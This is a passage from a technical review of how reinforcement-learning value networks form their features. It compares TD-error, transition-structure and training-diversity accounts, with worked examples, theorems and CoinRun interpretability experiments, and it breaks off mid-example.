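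### A proof for a two-layer network

The most detailed theoretical support comes from Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*. They constructed a family of environments in which they knew the right features and the learner did not. Each episode has H stages. At each stage the agent observes d numbers, x, which form a point on a sphere, and chooses one of A actions. Rewards and transitions depend on x only through certain quadratic features, such as the square of one particular weighted sum of the numbers. The average TD target for action a is therefore always a constant plus a quadratic signal:

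average target = cₐ + xᵀCₐx

where Cₐ is a d-by-d table of coefficients.

Each stage has its own two-layer network, which learns the action values using m hidden features of the form max(0, wⱼ·x). The hidden units start in matched pairs with opposite head weights, so every prediction starts at 0 but the hidden weights can still learn. The agent collects a batch of episodes by exploring at random, then takes one gradient step on all the weights and uses the updated networks to compute the next targets. The hidden weights change by TD error × head weight × input, as in the formula above.

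**One update improves the features.** To separate the features from the head, Li and colleagues read the updated features through the original head. Call this output F. They proved that the change in F lines up with the quadratic signal:

E[ xᵀCₐx × (F after − F before) ] ≥ k × (ηα_d²/d) × Σₐ ‖Cₐ‖²/A²

Here k is a positive constant, η is the effective step size for that stage, α_d is a number between 0.3 and 0.4 that comes from the geometry of the sphere, and ‖Cₐ‖² is the sum of the squared coefficients. The right side is positive only if the target contains a quadratic signal, so improvement is not guaranteed when the target is the same for every observation. The proof also requires enough data and a wide enough network.

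To isolate the effect of training the hidden layer, Li and colleagues compared the full update with one that changed only the head, using the same starting weights, data, targets and step size. Both updates produce the same new head, so any difference in the predictions comes from the hidden weights. In the limit of infinite data and width, the full update moves the prediction 2(d + 1) times as far towards the quadratic signal as the head-only update, where d is the number of values in each observation. For observations of 10 values, the ratio is 22.

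That ratio describes the size of one step, not the accuracy of the result. With 10 numbers and two actions, their formulas imply that a full update recovers less than 1% of the signal and a head-only update less than 0.04%. With enough data and width, however, a different head would predict the target accurately from the new features. One step of training does not find this head, which is the original head multiplied by a large constant, to amplify the small change in the features, plus suitable biases.

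**Inaccurate predictions can provide a learning signal for earlier stages.** In a special case with two actions, +1 and −1, the only reward comes at the last stage. After one update, the last network's predictions for the two actions might be c + βg and c − βg, where g is the correct quadratic feature and β is still much too small. The target for the previous stage uses the larger prediction, c + β|g|. This is higher on average for observations where g is strongly positive than for those where it is strongly negative. Because the previous action affects which observations are likely to come next, the previous network receives a weak quadratic signal even though its stage has no reward.

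The signal moves back one stage per update, so each network can start learning while the later ones are still improving. After K updates, the error in each network's predictions is at most exp(−λ₂K/16H), where λ₂ = 2α_d²(d + 1)/d², plus terms for limited data and width. This error excludes any constant shift shared by both actions, which does not affect which action looks better.

The signal is very weak at the early stages. In the smallest case the theorem covers, the correct signal at each stage is at most 1/96 as large as at the next, so two stages before the last it is less than 1/9,000 of its final-stage size. Li and colleagues show that with enough data, the features improve at the last two stages. For earlier stages, they have to assume the signal is strong enough to stand out from sampling noise.

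The construction also leaves out much of what makes real value networks hard to explain. Every stage has its own network, so learning about one stage cannot interfere with learning about another. Observations are spread evenly over the sphere during exploration, with no accidental cues like the corridor's clock. The network has only one hidden layer, and enough untrained random features could represent the right answer. The proof shows that TD errors improve the features quickly, but not that the task was impossible without them.

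The most important omission in the TD-error account is a comparison with Monte Carlo training. At the last stage, the TD target is the reward, so a Monte Carlo learner would make the same update. At earlier stages, the two differ. Random play earns ½ on average whatever the agent does at those stages, so the average Monte Carlo target is constant and contains no quadratic signal. But this difference arises because the TD target uses the better of the two next actions. A bootstrapped target that averaged over those actions would also be constant, because βg and −βg cancel.

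### Jumps in value that the agent never crosses

*Temporal Difference Learning with Neural Networks* (Penedones, Vincent and colleagues, 2018) reports a common situation in which TD learning handles abrupt jumps in value badly. If TD error made features sharp wherever value changes, TD learning should handle these jumps well.

They simulated an agent that wandered at random around two-dimensional maps with walls and small reward zones. A network had to learn the value of each position from its coordinates, using 100 recorded paths and γ = 0.99. Two points on opposite sides of a wall have nearly the same coordinates, but their values can be very different. Monte Carlo training made errors close to the walls, while TD training spread the errors much further. On a map with two separate rooms and a reward in only one, TD training gave positive values to much of the other room, where the true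 value was zero.

Penedones and colleagues call this leakage propagation, and they worked out a simple example of it. The agent moves along a line of states numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, going up with probability p and down with probability q = 1 − p, where p is less than ½. There are no rewards, so every true value is 0, but the network is stuck with a wrong value v₀ at state 0, as it might be next to a wall. TD learning then settles on V(s) = v₀ρˢ, where

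ρ = (1 − √(1 − 4pqγ²)) / (2pγ)

A Monte Carlo learner in the same position would predict the value of every other state correctly. With p = 0.4 and an error of 1 at state 0, a TD learner cannot reach the error-free solution. Its prediction ten states away is still wrong by 0.05 when γ = 0.9 and by 0.64 when γ = 0.99.

An earlier result by Yann Ollivier explains the pattern for policies like this one, where the agent makes each move as often as its reverse. Let e(s) be the predicted value minus the true value. TD learning then minimises

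γ × ½ × average of [e(s′) − e(s)]² + (1 − γ) × average of e(s)²

The first average is over the agent's moves and the second is over the states it visits. With γ = 0.99, nearly all the weight is on the first, which measures error in the difference in value between successive states. This fits the reward-change identity, which describes those differences. But the agent never walks through a wall, so no move connects the two sides, and the first average does not penalise a network for failing to distinguish them.

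Collecting a reward is different, because the agent experiences the states before and after it in succession. Penedones and colleagues note that the TD error is enough to train a network to tell such states apart. They add that the observations before and after a large reward may look very different, in which case a sudden drop in value over time causes no leakage. The TD-error account should therefore predict sharp features at rewards the agent collects, but not at every edge in the value function.

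A further test showed that the features caused much of the leakage. When the researchers replaced the coordinates with hand-made ones that moved the two sides of each wall apart, the TD predictions became much more accurate and the leakage disappeared. Networks trained by TD error alone had not learned such a representation, but the experiments used small networks and a random policy.

### Monte Carlo training has the same goal

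With a fixed policy, TD and Monte Carlo training estimate the same value function. If both learn it accurately, their final predictions change equally sharply around rewards, and occlusion maps of the output may look the same. TD error can explain more than this only if it changes the order of learning or the hidden features behind the predictions.

The corridor example illustrates this objection with numbers. In a table, each update adds αδ to a value that starts at 0, so the updates must add up to the true value. With a step size of 0.5, the errors over all of training total 1.458 at A, 1.62 at B, 1.8 at C and 2 at D. These totals are the same for TD and Monte Carlo learning. In the first TD episode, only D has an error, but the errors at the other squares occur in later episodes.

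The same holds in the idealised network where each state has its own features, if the head weights stay fixed. Each state's features move along w by a distance that depends only on its total error, so TD and Monte Carlo training end with identical features. The order of learning can affect the final features only if the head changes during training or the states share hidden weights. Both are true of real networks. In the corridor's first episode, TD learning adjusts the head using only D's features, while Monte Carlo learning uses a mixture of the features of all four squares. Later errors therefore move the features in different directions under the two methods.

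*Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* confirms that the final features usually differ in theory, but finds that they are the same if two conditions hold. The agent must be as likely to move from any state to another as to move back, and the reward signals that the network learns to predict must be orthogonal, meaning roughly that they do not overlap. The differences in that analysis depend on the game's transitions, so they do not show that TD features concentrate near rewards. Lyle and colleagues argue that TD training fits abrupt parts of the value function early.

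Performance results suggest that agents can learn from rare rewards without bootstrapping. In *TD or not TD*, Amiranashvili, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2018) trained agents to find health kits in a three-dimensional maze and varied how rare the kits were and how long the reward was delayed. In the hardest version, an agent moving at random found one kit every 6,440 steps on average. Monte Carlo training that predicted rewards over a limited number of future steps did no worse than TD training, even when rewards were rare or delayed.

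This counts against the view that useful features need TD errors. But Amiranashvili and colleagues measured scores, so it doesn't settle what the features are like. Their Monte Carlo agent also predicted rewards over several horizons, including very short ones. The target for a two-step prediction is non-zero only when a reward comes within the next two steps, so such an agent can concentrate its early learning near rewards without bootstrapping.

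### Blended targets spread the error

The λ-returns that normally train a PPO critic weight successive TD errors by powers of γλ. With γ = 0.999 and λ = 0.95, γλ is about 0.949. The weights add up to 1/(1 − 0.949), or about 20, which is a rough measure of how many steps the signal reaches.

If all predictions start at 0 and the agent then collects a reward of 1, the first errors are:

| Steps before the reward | One-step TD | λ = 0.95 | Monte Carlo |
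|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.90 |

In a game that lasts four steps, a PPO critic would therefore learn almost like a Monte Carlo learner. In a game that lasts several hundred, its first errors would still be concentrated near the reward, but spread over dozens of states. The TD-error account is still viable in a weaker form, which predicts a broad region of early learning rather than a sharp peak at the state where the reward arrives. In tests on trained agents, the absence of a sharp peak in a PPO critic would not be evidence against the account.

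### From states to inputs

The argument so far is that the features learn most from states with large TD errors. The update rule does not by itself support the stronger conclusion, which some people draw, that TD error makes a value function depend on particular inputs, such as the coin and not the clock. Each state has only one TD error, and it multiplies the changes for every input.

Suppose the corridor network has one input for each square, clock reading and wall colour, set to 1 when it applies and 0 otherwise. When the agent first earns the coin, the inputs for "square D", "clock at 3" and "red wall" are all 1. For any active feature of the form max(0, u·x), the update changes the weights on these three inputs by the same amount, so the TD error at D strengthens the accidental cues as much as the real one.

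Later errors can undo part of this. The red wall also appears on A, B and C, where it adds too much value, and it is sometimes absent when the agent reaches D. Both situations produce errors that reduce the wall's influence. The clock produces no such errors because it always matches the square in training, so a network can keep using the clock and still have zero TD error everywhere.

This problem does not arise in the environments of Li and colleagues. In their special case, the correct feature at every stage after the first depends on one direction in the space of observations. The average update moves the hidden weights towards or away from that direction, so TD errors do select the right part of the input. This works because the observations cover the sphere evenly and no other direction predicts the target equally well, whereas in the corridor the clock predicts the target as well as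 position does.

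## The view that features follow the environment's transitions

TD learning moves the prediction for each state towards the prediction for the next one, so the agent's movements affect what it learns even where it receives no reward. Some researchers see this as the main influence on a value network's features. They think the features come to reflect which states lead to which, and especially the patterns that change slowly as the agent moves. Their theorems are precise, but most of them describe an agent that predicts many rewards at once or none, whereas the TD-error account is about an agent that predicts a single reward.

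### The patterns in a transition matrix

Suppose the agent in the four-square game wanders instead of always stepping right. It moves left or right with equal probability, a move off either end leaves it where it is, and the game never ends. The transition matrix P lists the probability of each move:

| From | to A | to B | to C | to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| B | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
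| C | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| D | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |

Multiplying P by a list of values, one per square, replaces each value with the average value of the squares the agent may reach next. This usually changes the shape of the list. An eigenvector is a list that keeps its shape, because P multiplies every entry by the same number, the eigenvalue μ. This matrix has four eigenvectors:

| Eigenvalue μ | A | B | C | D | Average squared change per step |
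|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.38 | −0.38 | −0.92 | 0.59 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| −0.71 | 0.38 | −0.92 | 0.92 | −0.38 | 3.41 |

The last column is relative to the eigenvector's own average square. It follows from a short calculation. If v is an eigenvector and the agent has been walking for a long time, the average of v(s)v(s′) is μ times the average of v(s)², so

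average of [v(s′) − v(s)]² = 2(1 − μ) × average of v(s)²

Eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are therefore the smooth components, which change little from one step to the next.

Any function of the four squares is a weighted sum of these eigenvectors. The Bellman equation turns a reward function into a value function by multiplying each component by 1/(1 − γμ). With γ = 0.9, the multipliers are 10, 2.75, 1 and 0.61, from the smoothest component to the roughest. If each step from D earns 1 and other steps earn nothing, the values rise gradually from A to D: 1.53, 1.87, 2.63 and 3.97. The value function is smoother than the reward function however the agent learns, so smooth features alone are not evidence of bootstrapping.

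### What bootstrapping adds

*On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* compares how TD and Monte Carlo learners reach the same values. It starts with a table of values and treats many small updates as continuous change, with one unit of time equal to 1/α updates per state. Under Monte Carlo, every component of the error shrinks as exp(−t). Under one-step TD, the component for eigenvalue μ shrinks as exp(−(1 − γμ)t), so smooth errors last longest.

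The difference is easiest to see without any reward. Suppose every true value is 0, but the agent starts with a wrong prediction of 1 for D. With γ = 0.9, the predictions after five units of time are:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| TD | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Monte Carlo | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

The Monte Carlo learner has almost removed the mistake, while the TD learner has spread it into a slope close to a mixture of the two smoothest eigenvectors. The TD learner's predictions now contain information about the layout of the game, although it has never received a reward.

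The proof assumes that the eigenvalues are real and all differ in absolute value, and it ranks them by absolute value. But the decay rate 1 − γμ depends on the sign of the eigenvalue μ, so the eigenvalues should be ranked from most positive to most negative. In the wandering game, 0.71 and −0.71 have the same absolute value, but the component for −0.71 vanishes fastest and the one for 0.71 lasts second longest.

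The original corridor is a harder case for the theory because the agent only moves right and the game ends after D. The only eigenvalue is therefore 0, and its only eigenvector is zero everywhere except A. The theory is most useful for agents that move back and forth among the same states.

The view also applies less strongly to blended targets such as λ-returns, where the error in each component shrinks at a rate of (1 − γμ)/(1 − λγμ). In the wandering game with γ = 0.9, the roughest error shrinks about 16 times as fast as the smoothest under one-step TD, but only 1.5 times as fast when λ = 0.95. In a PPO critic with γ near 1, the effect should be clear mainly for patterns that last much longer than about 20 steps.

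### When the features and the head learn together

A network doesn't keep a table. In the idealised case where each state has its own features, the features Φ and the head weights w change together:

change in Φ = α δ wᵀ

change in w = β Φᵀδ

Here δ is the vector of average TD errors at each state, and α and β are the learning rates for the features and the head. As before, each state's features move along w in proportion to that state's own error, but the head sums updates from all states. The result for tables does not hold for these equations, and the features need not reflect the transition structure at all.

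Rare rewards are one reason, because an agent that has found none may shrink its head to zero. The equations show why this is likely. When α and β are equal, training preserves the sum of each feature's squares over all states minus the square of its head weight. With 100 states, one feature equal to 1 everywhere and a head weight of 1, this difference is 100 − 1 = 99. Once the predictions have reached zero, the head weight must be 0 and the feature must be √0.99, or about 0.995, a change of only half a per cent.

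A simulation in the same paper, of a random walk through four connected rooms with 105 squares and no reward, fits this calculation. With one head, the features stayed nearly fixed. The stall need not be permanent, since an unexpected reward produces an error that makes the head grow again. In a real network, states also share hidden weights, which, like the head, collect updates from every state, so the imbalance should be smaller. Still, when an agent has one prediction and no reward, its features come to reflect little about transitions, as one would expect from the TD-error account.

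### Features that serve many value functions

Even with a reward, one prediction may not require informative features. In *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues (2019) point out that a single feature equal to the value function, with a head weight of 1, gives perfect predictions. They consider this a poor representation because an agent usually needs to do more than predict one policy's value. So they judge features by how well weighted sums of them fit the value functions of all policies in the same game, with the reward held fixed.

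The idea was tested by training networks with 16 features in a four-room grid with a goal. One network learned the value function of a policy that moved at random. Its features resembled that value function or its negative, and captured little beyond the distance to the goal. A second network learned 1,000 value functions from policies that sought high values in some states and low values in others. Its features picked out rooms, parts of rooms and paths between distant squares.

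The researchers then used the features to learn the best policy. The features from the single value function failed, even when the network had more of them. Those from the 1,000 selected policies worked about as well as proto-value functions, an older kind of feature calculated from the transitions and closely related to the smooth eigenvectors above. A third network also learned the value functions of 1,000 policies, but these were chosen at random. Its features were worse than the first network's because almost all of those policies avoided the goal.

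These networks learned from precomputed values, without bootstrapping. Transitions can therefore shape features through the targets alone, provided the network has enough different targets to fit.

### Many heads during TD learning

An auxiliary task is an extra prediction that a network makes from the same features as its main one. *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* analyses the effect of adding very many of them. In the simplest version, every head predicts the same value function using its own fixed random weights. Together, the heads make each feature, viewed as a list of numbers with one per state, change as a table of values would. Without reward, K features shrink towards zero and come to span nearly the same functions as the K smoothest eigenvectors.

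When there is a reward, the outcome depends on how one scales the network as the number of heads grows. If the feature learning rate shrinks, the reward's effect averages out and the features behave as if there were no reward. If the initial head weights shrink instead, the reward keeps its effect, and each feature ends up as a random multiple of the true value function. In that case the transitions determine how the features change during training, but the function they converge to depends on the reward.

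Ordinary agents train their heads, which changes the result. The researchers repeated the four-room simulation without reward, using 10 features and 20 trainable heads. Early on, a feature resembled one of the smooth eigenvectors, but it later turned into the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue, which changes sharply from square to square. The researchers left this reversal for future work. Although it comes from a simulation of one small environment, it exposes a serious gap in the argument that TD learning favours smooth features.

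Features that shrink to zero are useless to an agent, so the researchers also considered heads with different, randomly generated rewards. In theory, if the heads are fixed, the features then end up as random mixtures of the corresponding value functions instead of collapsing.

They tested this on Atari with Double DQN, a variant of the deep Q-network. Random rewards generally helped on *Montezuma's Revenge* and on a version of *Pong* that hid the penalty for losing a point, two games where real rewards were rare. They also helped in games with frequent rewards, although training on *Seaquest* was unstable. On three other games that the researchers altered to make rewards rare, no agent reached a reasonable score. These tests measured scores, so they are evidence that random rewards are useful, but they did not directly test whether the features matched the theory.

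### Reversible environments and random rewards

Tang and Munos (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, analysed features and heads that train together. Their first theorem requires the environment to be reversible under the agent's policy, which means that the agent makes each move as often as the opposite move. Their measure of the overall error, E, combines errors in the values with errors in the differences between successive values, and is half the quantity in Ollivier's result for TD learning. They showed that joint TD training of the features and head is gradient descent on E, so E keeps falling until the features and head stop changing.

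This theorem holds for any reward, so it is consistent with the TD-error account. It applies to the wandering game but not to the corridor, where the agent never steps left. It does not specify what the features look like, and training might stop before E reaches its lowest possible value. In simulations of 100 random environments that mostly violated the reversibility condition, E still tended to fall, though not at every moment.

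Tang and Munos needed stronger assumptions to describe the features themselves. They assumed that the transition matrix is symmetric and that the head is always at the TD solution for the current features, as if it learned infinitely faster than the features do. They also assumed that RRᵀ = I, where R is the table of rewards with a row for each state and a column for each reward function. This requires at least as many reward functions as states, so a single reward function cannot satisfy it in any game with more than one state.

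Under these conditions, the following score never falls:

f(Φ) = trace of Φᵀ(I − γP)⁻¹Φ

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the features are eigenvectors of length 1, the score is the sum of their multipliers 1/(1 − γμ). For two features in the wandering game, the score is 10 + 2.75 = 12.75 for the smoothest pair and 1 + 0.61 = 1.61 for the roughest. Training also preserves the features' lengths and the angles between them, so they cannot all become the same pattern. The features gradually move toward the leading eigenvectors of P, which is a form of spectral decomposition. But training can stop at any set of eigenvectors, and the theorem does not guarantee that it reaches the best one.

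Many independent random rewards come close to satisfying the condition on R. Such rewards favour no pattern over any other, so the multipliers determine which patterns matter. In tests with 30 states and two features, Tang and Munos compared one, two, four and eight random rewards in environments without symmetric transitions. With more rewards, the score rose faster and ended higher. With eight, it passed 0.8, where 1 is the maximum for a symmetric matrix. With a single reward, the features captured less about the transitions, probably because the reward itself also influences the features.

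The Atari results were weaker. Across 15 games with three runs each, adding 16 random rewards to a DQN gave only a marginal improvement over a DQN with a well-chosen learning rate. Making the head learn faster, as the theory assumes, usually made the agent worse. Tang and Munos suggest that a fast head removes much of the error on its own, leaving the hidden layers less to learn from. Assuming a fast head makes the mathematics tractable, but using one seems to hinder feature learning in practice.

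### How TD features differ from Monte Carlo features

When an agent predicts several value functions with a limited number of features, the choice of target affects which features it learns. *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* explains this effect most clearly, again for the case where each state's features can be adjusted separately.

Take a game with two states. From A, the agent stays with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves to B. From B, it stays or moves with equal probability. The network has one feature and predicts two value functions, one for a reward of 1 per step in A and one for a reward of 1 per step in B. With γ = 0.9, the true values are:

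| | Value at A | Value at B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in A | 8.59 | 7.03 |
| Reward in B | 1.41 | 2.97 |

Suppose training visits both states equally often. Monte Carlo training finds the single shape that fits both rows with the least squared error. The first row dominates because its numbers are larger, so the feature is proportional to (1, 0.87). In general, Monte Carlo features span the leading left singular vectors of the table of target values, which are the patterns that account for most of the sum of the squared targets.

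TD training instead leads to (1, 1), the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. A bootstrapped target is the reward plus γP times the current prediction, so features can stop changing only if multiplying each one by P gives a weighted sum of the same features. The theorem assumes real eigenvalues, one reward per state, equal visits to every state and a head that stays converged as the features change. It shows that sets of eigenvectors other than the leading ones are unstable, so a small disturbance moves the features away from them. It does not prove that training reaches the leading set.

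Sometimes the features never settle. If an agent moves around a cycle of three states, two of the three eigenvalues are complex, and no pair of real features both contains the constant pattern and satisfies the resting condition. In a simulation, a pair of TD features kept rotating, but this did not harm the main value function because every position of the features was equally good for learning it.

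The researchers tested the main predictions on 30 randomly generated environments with 50 states. TD and Monte Carlo methods learned different features, and each set matched the theory's prediction. When the transition matrices were symmetric, both methods learned the same features.

### The case of a single reward

The assumptions about reward decide how far all this conflicts with the TD-error account:

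| Source | Rewards | Result for the features |
|---|---|---|
| *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* | None, with endlessly many fixed heads | They approach the smoothest eigenvectors |
| Tang and Munos, error theorem | Any | Value error falls, features unspecified |
| Tang and Munos, feature theorem | At least as many as there are states | They move towards the smoothest eigenvectors |
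| *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* | One per state | Only the smoothest eigenvectors can be stable |

An ordinary agent has one reward and one trained head. *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning* includes a general resting condition from which this case follows. Let G be the table of rewards and Ξ a diagonal matrix of how often training visits each state. Once the head has settled, the features are at rest only if the matrix

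(I − γP)⁻¹GGᵀΞ

turns each feature into a weighted sum of the features. With one reward r, this matrix turns any function f into the average of r × f, multiplied by the true value function V. The features can therefore be at rest in only two situations. Either some weighted sum of them equals V exactly, or the average product of every feature with the reward is zero. In the second situation the settled head is zero, and the features have stalled.

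The eigenvectors of P no longer appear in this condition. Transitions still help determine V and how the network learns it, but they do not force the features to include patterns that V does not need. The eigenvector theorems and the TD-error account therefore mostly describe different cases. They would be competing explanations for an agent with many auxiliary predictions, where the eigenvector theorems have better support.

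### Slow inputs that do not affect the reward

The two views lead to different predictions about inputs that change slowly but are unrelated to reward. Suppose the wandering game has a wall that is red or blue and has a 1% chance of switching colour at each step. The pattern that is +1 for red and −1 for blue is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.98, so it is smoother than the left-to-right pattern, whose eigenvalue is 0.71.

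A network that predicts many random rewards with only two features should therefore use those features for the constant pattern and the wall's colour, leaving none for the agent's position. This assumes that the random rewards depend on everything on the screen, as they can in the Atari experiments, where randomly initialised networks generated them. A network that predicts only the real reward doesn't need to represent the colour in the long run, because the true value function doesn't depend on it.

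Even so, a TD learner may be slow to lose a dependence on colour that it had by chance at the start. With a tabular value function and γ = 0.9, an error in the colour pattern is still 31% of its original size after ten units of time under TD training, compared with less than 0.01% under Monte Carlo training. An experimenter could look for both effects by hiding the wall during training and recording changes in the features and the value separately.

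The corridor's clock always matches the agent's square in training, so a network can produce any pattern over the visited states from either input. This means that neither the transitions nor smoothness determines which input the network uses.

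## The view that the variety of training situations decides the features

If the clock and the agent's position match in every training episode in the corridor, neither TD error nor the transitions can determine which one the network uses. The third view, which extends this point to whole games, is that a network stops depending on accidental cues when its training situations are varied enough for those cues to fail. Most of the evidence comes from games with computer-generated levels, because experimenters can change the number of training levels while keeping the game and the learning algorithm the same.

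### The diversity hypothesis

A team studying an agent that played *CoinRun* gave this view its best-known form in 2020 and called it the diversity hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, a network will usually develop interpretable features at a particular level of abstraction if and only if its training situations vary enough at that level. Interpretable features are hidden features that a person can match to something recognisable, such as a coin. Colours and edges are at a low level of abstraction, whole objects are higher, and combinations of objects are higher still.

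The team supported "only if" by arguing that people can usually interpret a feature only if it is fairly general, and that a network that memorises its training situations does as well as one with general features when those situations vary little. They did not expect "if" to hold strictly, because a feature must also be relevant to the task. For example, wall colour is not useful to a value function if it doesn't affect the reward, however much it varies. They still expected "if" to hold often in practice, because they thought a lack of variety is usually what stops a network from generalising.

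Interpretability is different from dependence on the right inputs. A network could detect coins through a combination of features that nobody can interpret, or have a very clear feature for an irrelevant cloud.

### Finding features for coins, enemies and buzzsaws

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced *CoinRun* as a test of how well agents cope with new levels. The agent starts at the far left of a level, and a coin lies at the far right. Touching any obstacle in between kills the agent. The coin is the only reward, and a level ends when the agent collects it, dies or takes 1,000 steps. The game builds each level from a number called a seed, so the supply of new levels is practically unlimited.

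The team trained a convolutional network on this supply of levels for about 2 billion steps, using PPO with γ = 0.999. The network had no memory and received one 64-by-64 image at a time, with the agent's speed drawn in a corner. The actor and critic shared every layer except their output units. If the coin gives a reward of 1, the value is the probability of reaching it, discounted slightly for the time needed to get there. The trained agent failed about one level in 200.

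To find out what the value depended on, the team applied integrated gradients to the third convolutional layer instead of the pixels, using a baseline in which every activation in that layer was zero. The method gives one number for each of the layer's 32 channels at each position in the image. A positive number means that the activation raised the predicted value.

The team then grouped the channels by non-negative matrix factorisation:

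1. Compute the attributions for a few thousand images from the agent's play.
2. Separate the positive and negative parts, so that no entry is below zero.
3. Arrange them in a table with a row for each image position and a column for each channel.
4. Approximate this table by the product of two smaller ones. One lists a few groups of channels, and the other lists how strongly each group contributes at each position.

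The team labeled each group by looking at the image patches that activated it most. With four groups, the labels were buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right. Grouping the attributions worked better than grouping the activations, because a channel can respond strongly to an image without affecting the value.

The features sometimes responded to the wrong thing. At one point the predicted value rose from 95% to 98% for one step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background lay next to a wall and activated the coin feature. At another point it fell from 94% to 85% when the crouching agent activated the buzzsaw feature. The team suspected that the network recognised objects by small patterns of pixels, which are reliable only on the kinds of image it was trained on.

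Attribution is also difficult when things always appear together. A coin and a long wall both appear at the end of every *CoinRun* level. If the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Training on more levels does not determine which, because they all end the same way. A hundred thousand levels vary widely in the layout of obstacles but always have the coin at the end, and agents trained on them can run past a coin that experimenters have moved.

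### Removing a feature from the network

The team tested its labels by removing features. If v is the direction of a feature in the layer's activations, multiplying the activations by

P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

removes the part that lies along v and leaves the rest. With v = (1, 0), for example, the activations (3, 2) become (0, 2). The team built this change into the weights of the next layer and ran each edited network on 10,000 levels. The table shows the percentage of levels that the agent failed, by cause:

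| Network | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made the agent run into buzzsaws but did not make it worse at anything else. This is much stronger evidence than a saliency map, because the team predicted which failures would increase and then caused them. The smaller rise in failures on right-moving enemies is probably due to enemies that change direction.

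The edit made the agent only partly blind to buzzsaws. Failures rose by 12.4 percentage points, about 39% of the rise when buzzsaws were invisible, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them. Repeating the edit raised this share to around 50% at most before the agent's other abilities suffered.

The test measured failures, not predicted values. The team had found the features by their effect on the value, but the actor uses the same layers and controls whether the agent jumps over buzzsaws. The results therefore directly confirm what the policy depends on, but the main evidence for the value function is still the attribution.

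### From 100 to 100,000 training levels

To test the diversity hypothesis itself, the team trained two networks at each of seven numbers of levels. Two researchers then rated eight features in each network without being told how many levels it had trained on. A feature rated well if it consistently picked out the same kind of object and its effect on the value made sense. The averages were:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
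|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 84% |

Every network completed more than 99% of its training levels, so the networks with obscure features had not simply learned the task less well.

Between 100 and 1,000 training levels, success on new levels rose by 11 percentage points, but the ratings did not improve. The ratings improved mostly between 3,000 and 30,000 training levels, when the agents were already completing 90% of new levels. An agent can evidently generalise quite well with features that people find hard to interpret.

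The ratings were also very noisy. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. Small differences between networks trained on few levels therefore mean little. The overall rise is much clearer, since the lowest of the four ratings at 30,000 levels was 75% and the highest at 3,000 was 45%.

The team called the results "primarily illustrative" and the hypothesis "highly unproven". The raters could partly guess how many levels a network had been trained on, because the predicted value follows a smoother curve in networks trained on few levels. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which may have exaggerated it. The rating rule counted background objects as irrelevant, so a network that used the scenery was bound to score badly, even if a person could see exactly which piece of scenery it used. The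 scores may therefore be better evidence about reliance on accidental cues than about interpretability.

Evidence on levels of abstraction is more limited. The team found clear features mainly in the third of the five convolutional layers, which represents objects, and *CoinRun* randomises the arrangement of objects. The game draws its objects from only a few pictures, and the earlier layers seemed to have memorised their colours. Both findings fit the hypothesis well. But when the team retrained the network with computer-generated pictures, one of their methods for visualising features still produced only clouds of colour. They suggested that variety may have to be judged against what the task requires, since small patterns of pixels may be enough to play *CoinRun* however varied its pictures are.

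### Why the background can predict the reward

In a network trained on 100 levels, the value rose smoothly as the agent moved through a level, and the features picked out irrelevant background objects. The team took this as a sign that the network had memorised how many steps were left.

This works because of discounting. With γ = 0.999, a coin worth 1 has a value of 0.905 when it is 100 steps away, 0.951 at 50 steps and 0.990 at 10 steps. If the agent nearly always gets the coin, the number of steps left accounts for almost all the differences in value. In a set of 100 levels, a piece of scenery may appear in only one place, always about the same number of steps from the coin. A feature that detects this scenery predicts the value correctly every time. On a new level, similar scenery may appear at any distance from the coin, and the prediction fails.

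Obstacles may also matter less to an agent that has memorised its levels. The networks trained on 100 levels failed about 0.035% of them, while those trained on 100,000 failed about 0.53%, roughly 15 times the rate. The returns of the second group therefore included more cases in which an enemy or a buzzsaw kept the agent from the coin. Since the true value function depends on the policy, part of the change in features could reflect a real change in what the value depends on, and the experiment cannot separate this from the effect of better generalisation.

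Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, give a clear example from *Ninja*, a Procgen game in which reaching the goal earns 10. Two of its levels open with the same arrangement of objects, but one has a black background and the other a blue one. A PPO agent finishes the first in 24 steps and the second in 50. With γ = 0.999, the opening values are

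10 × 0.999²⁴ = 9.76 and 10 × 0.999⁵⁰ = 9.51

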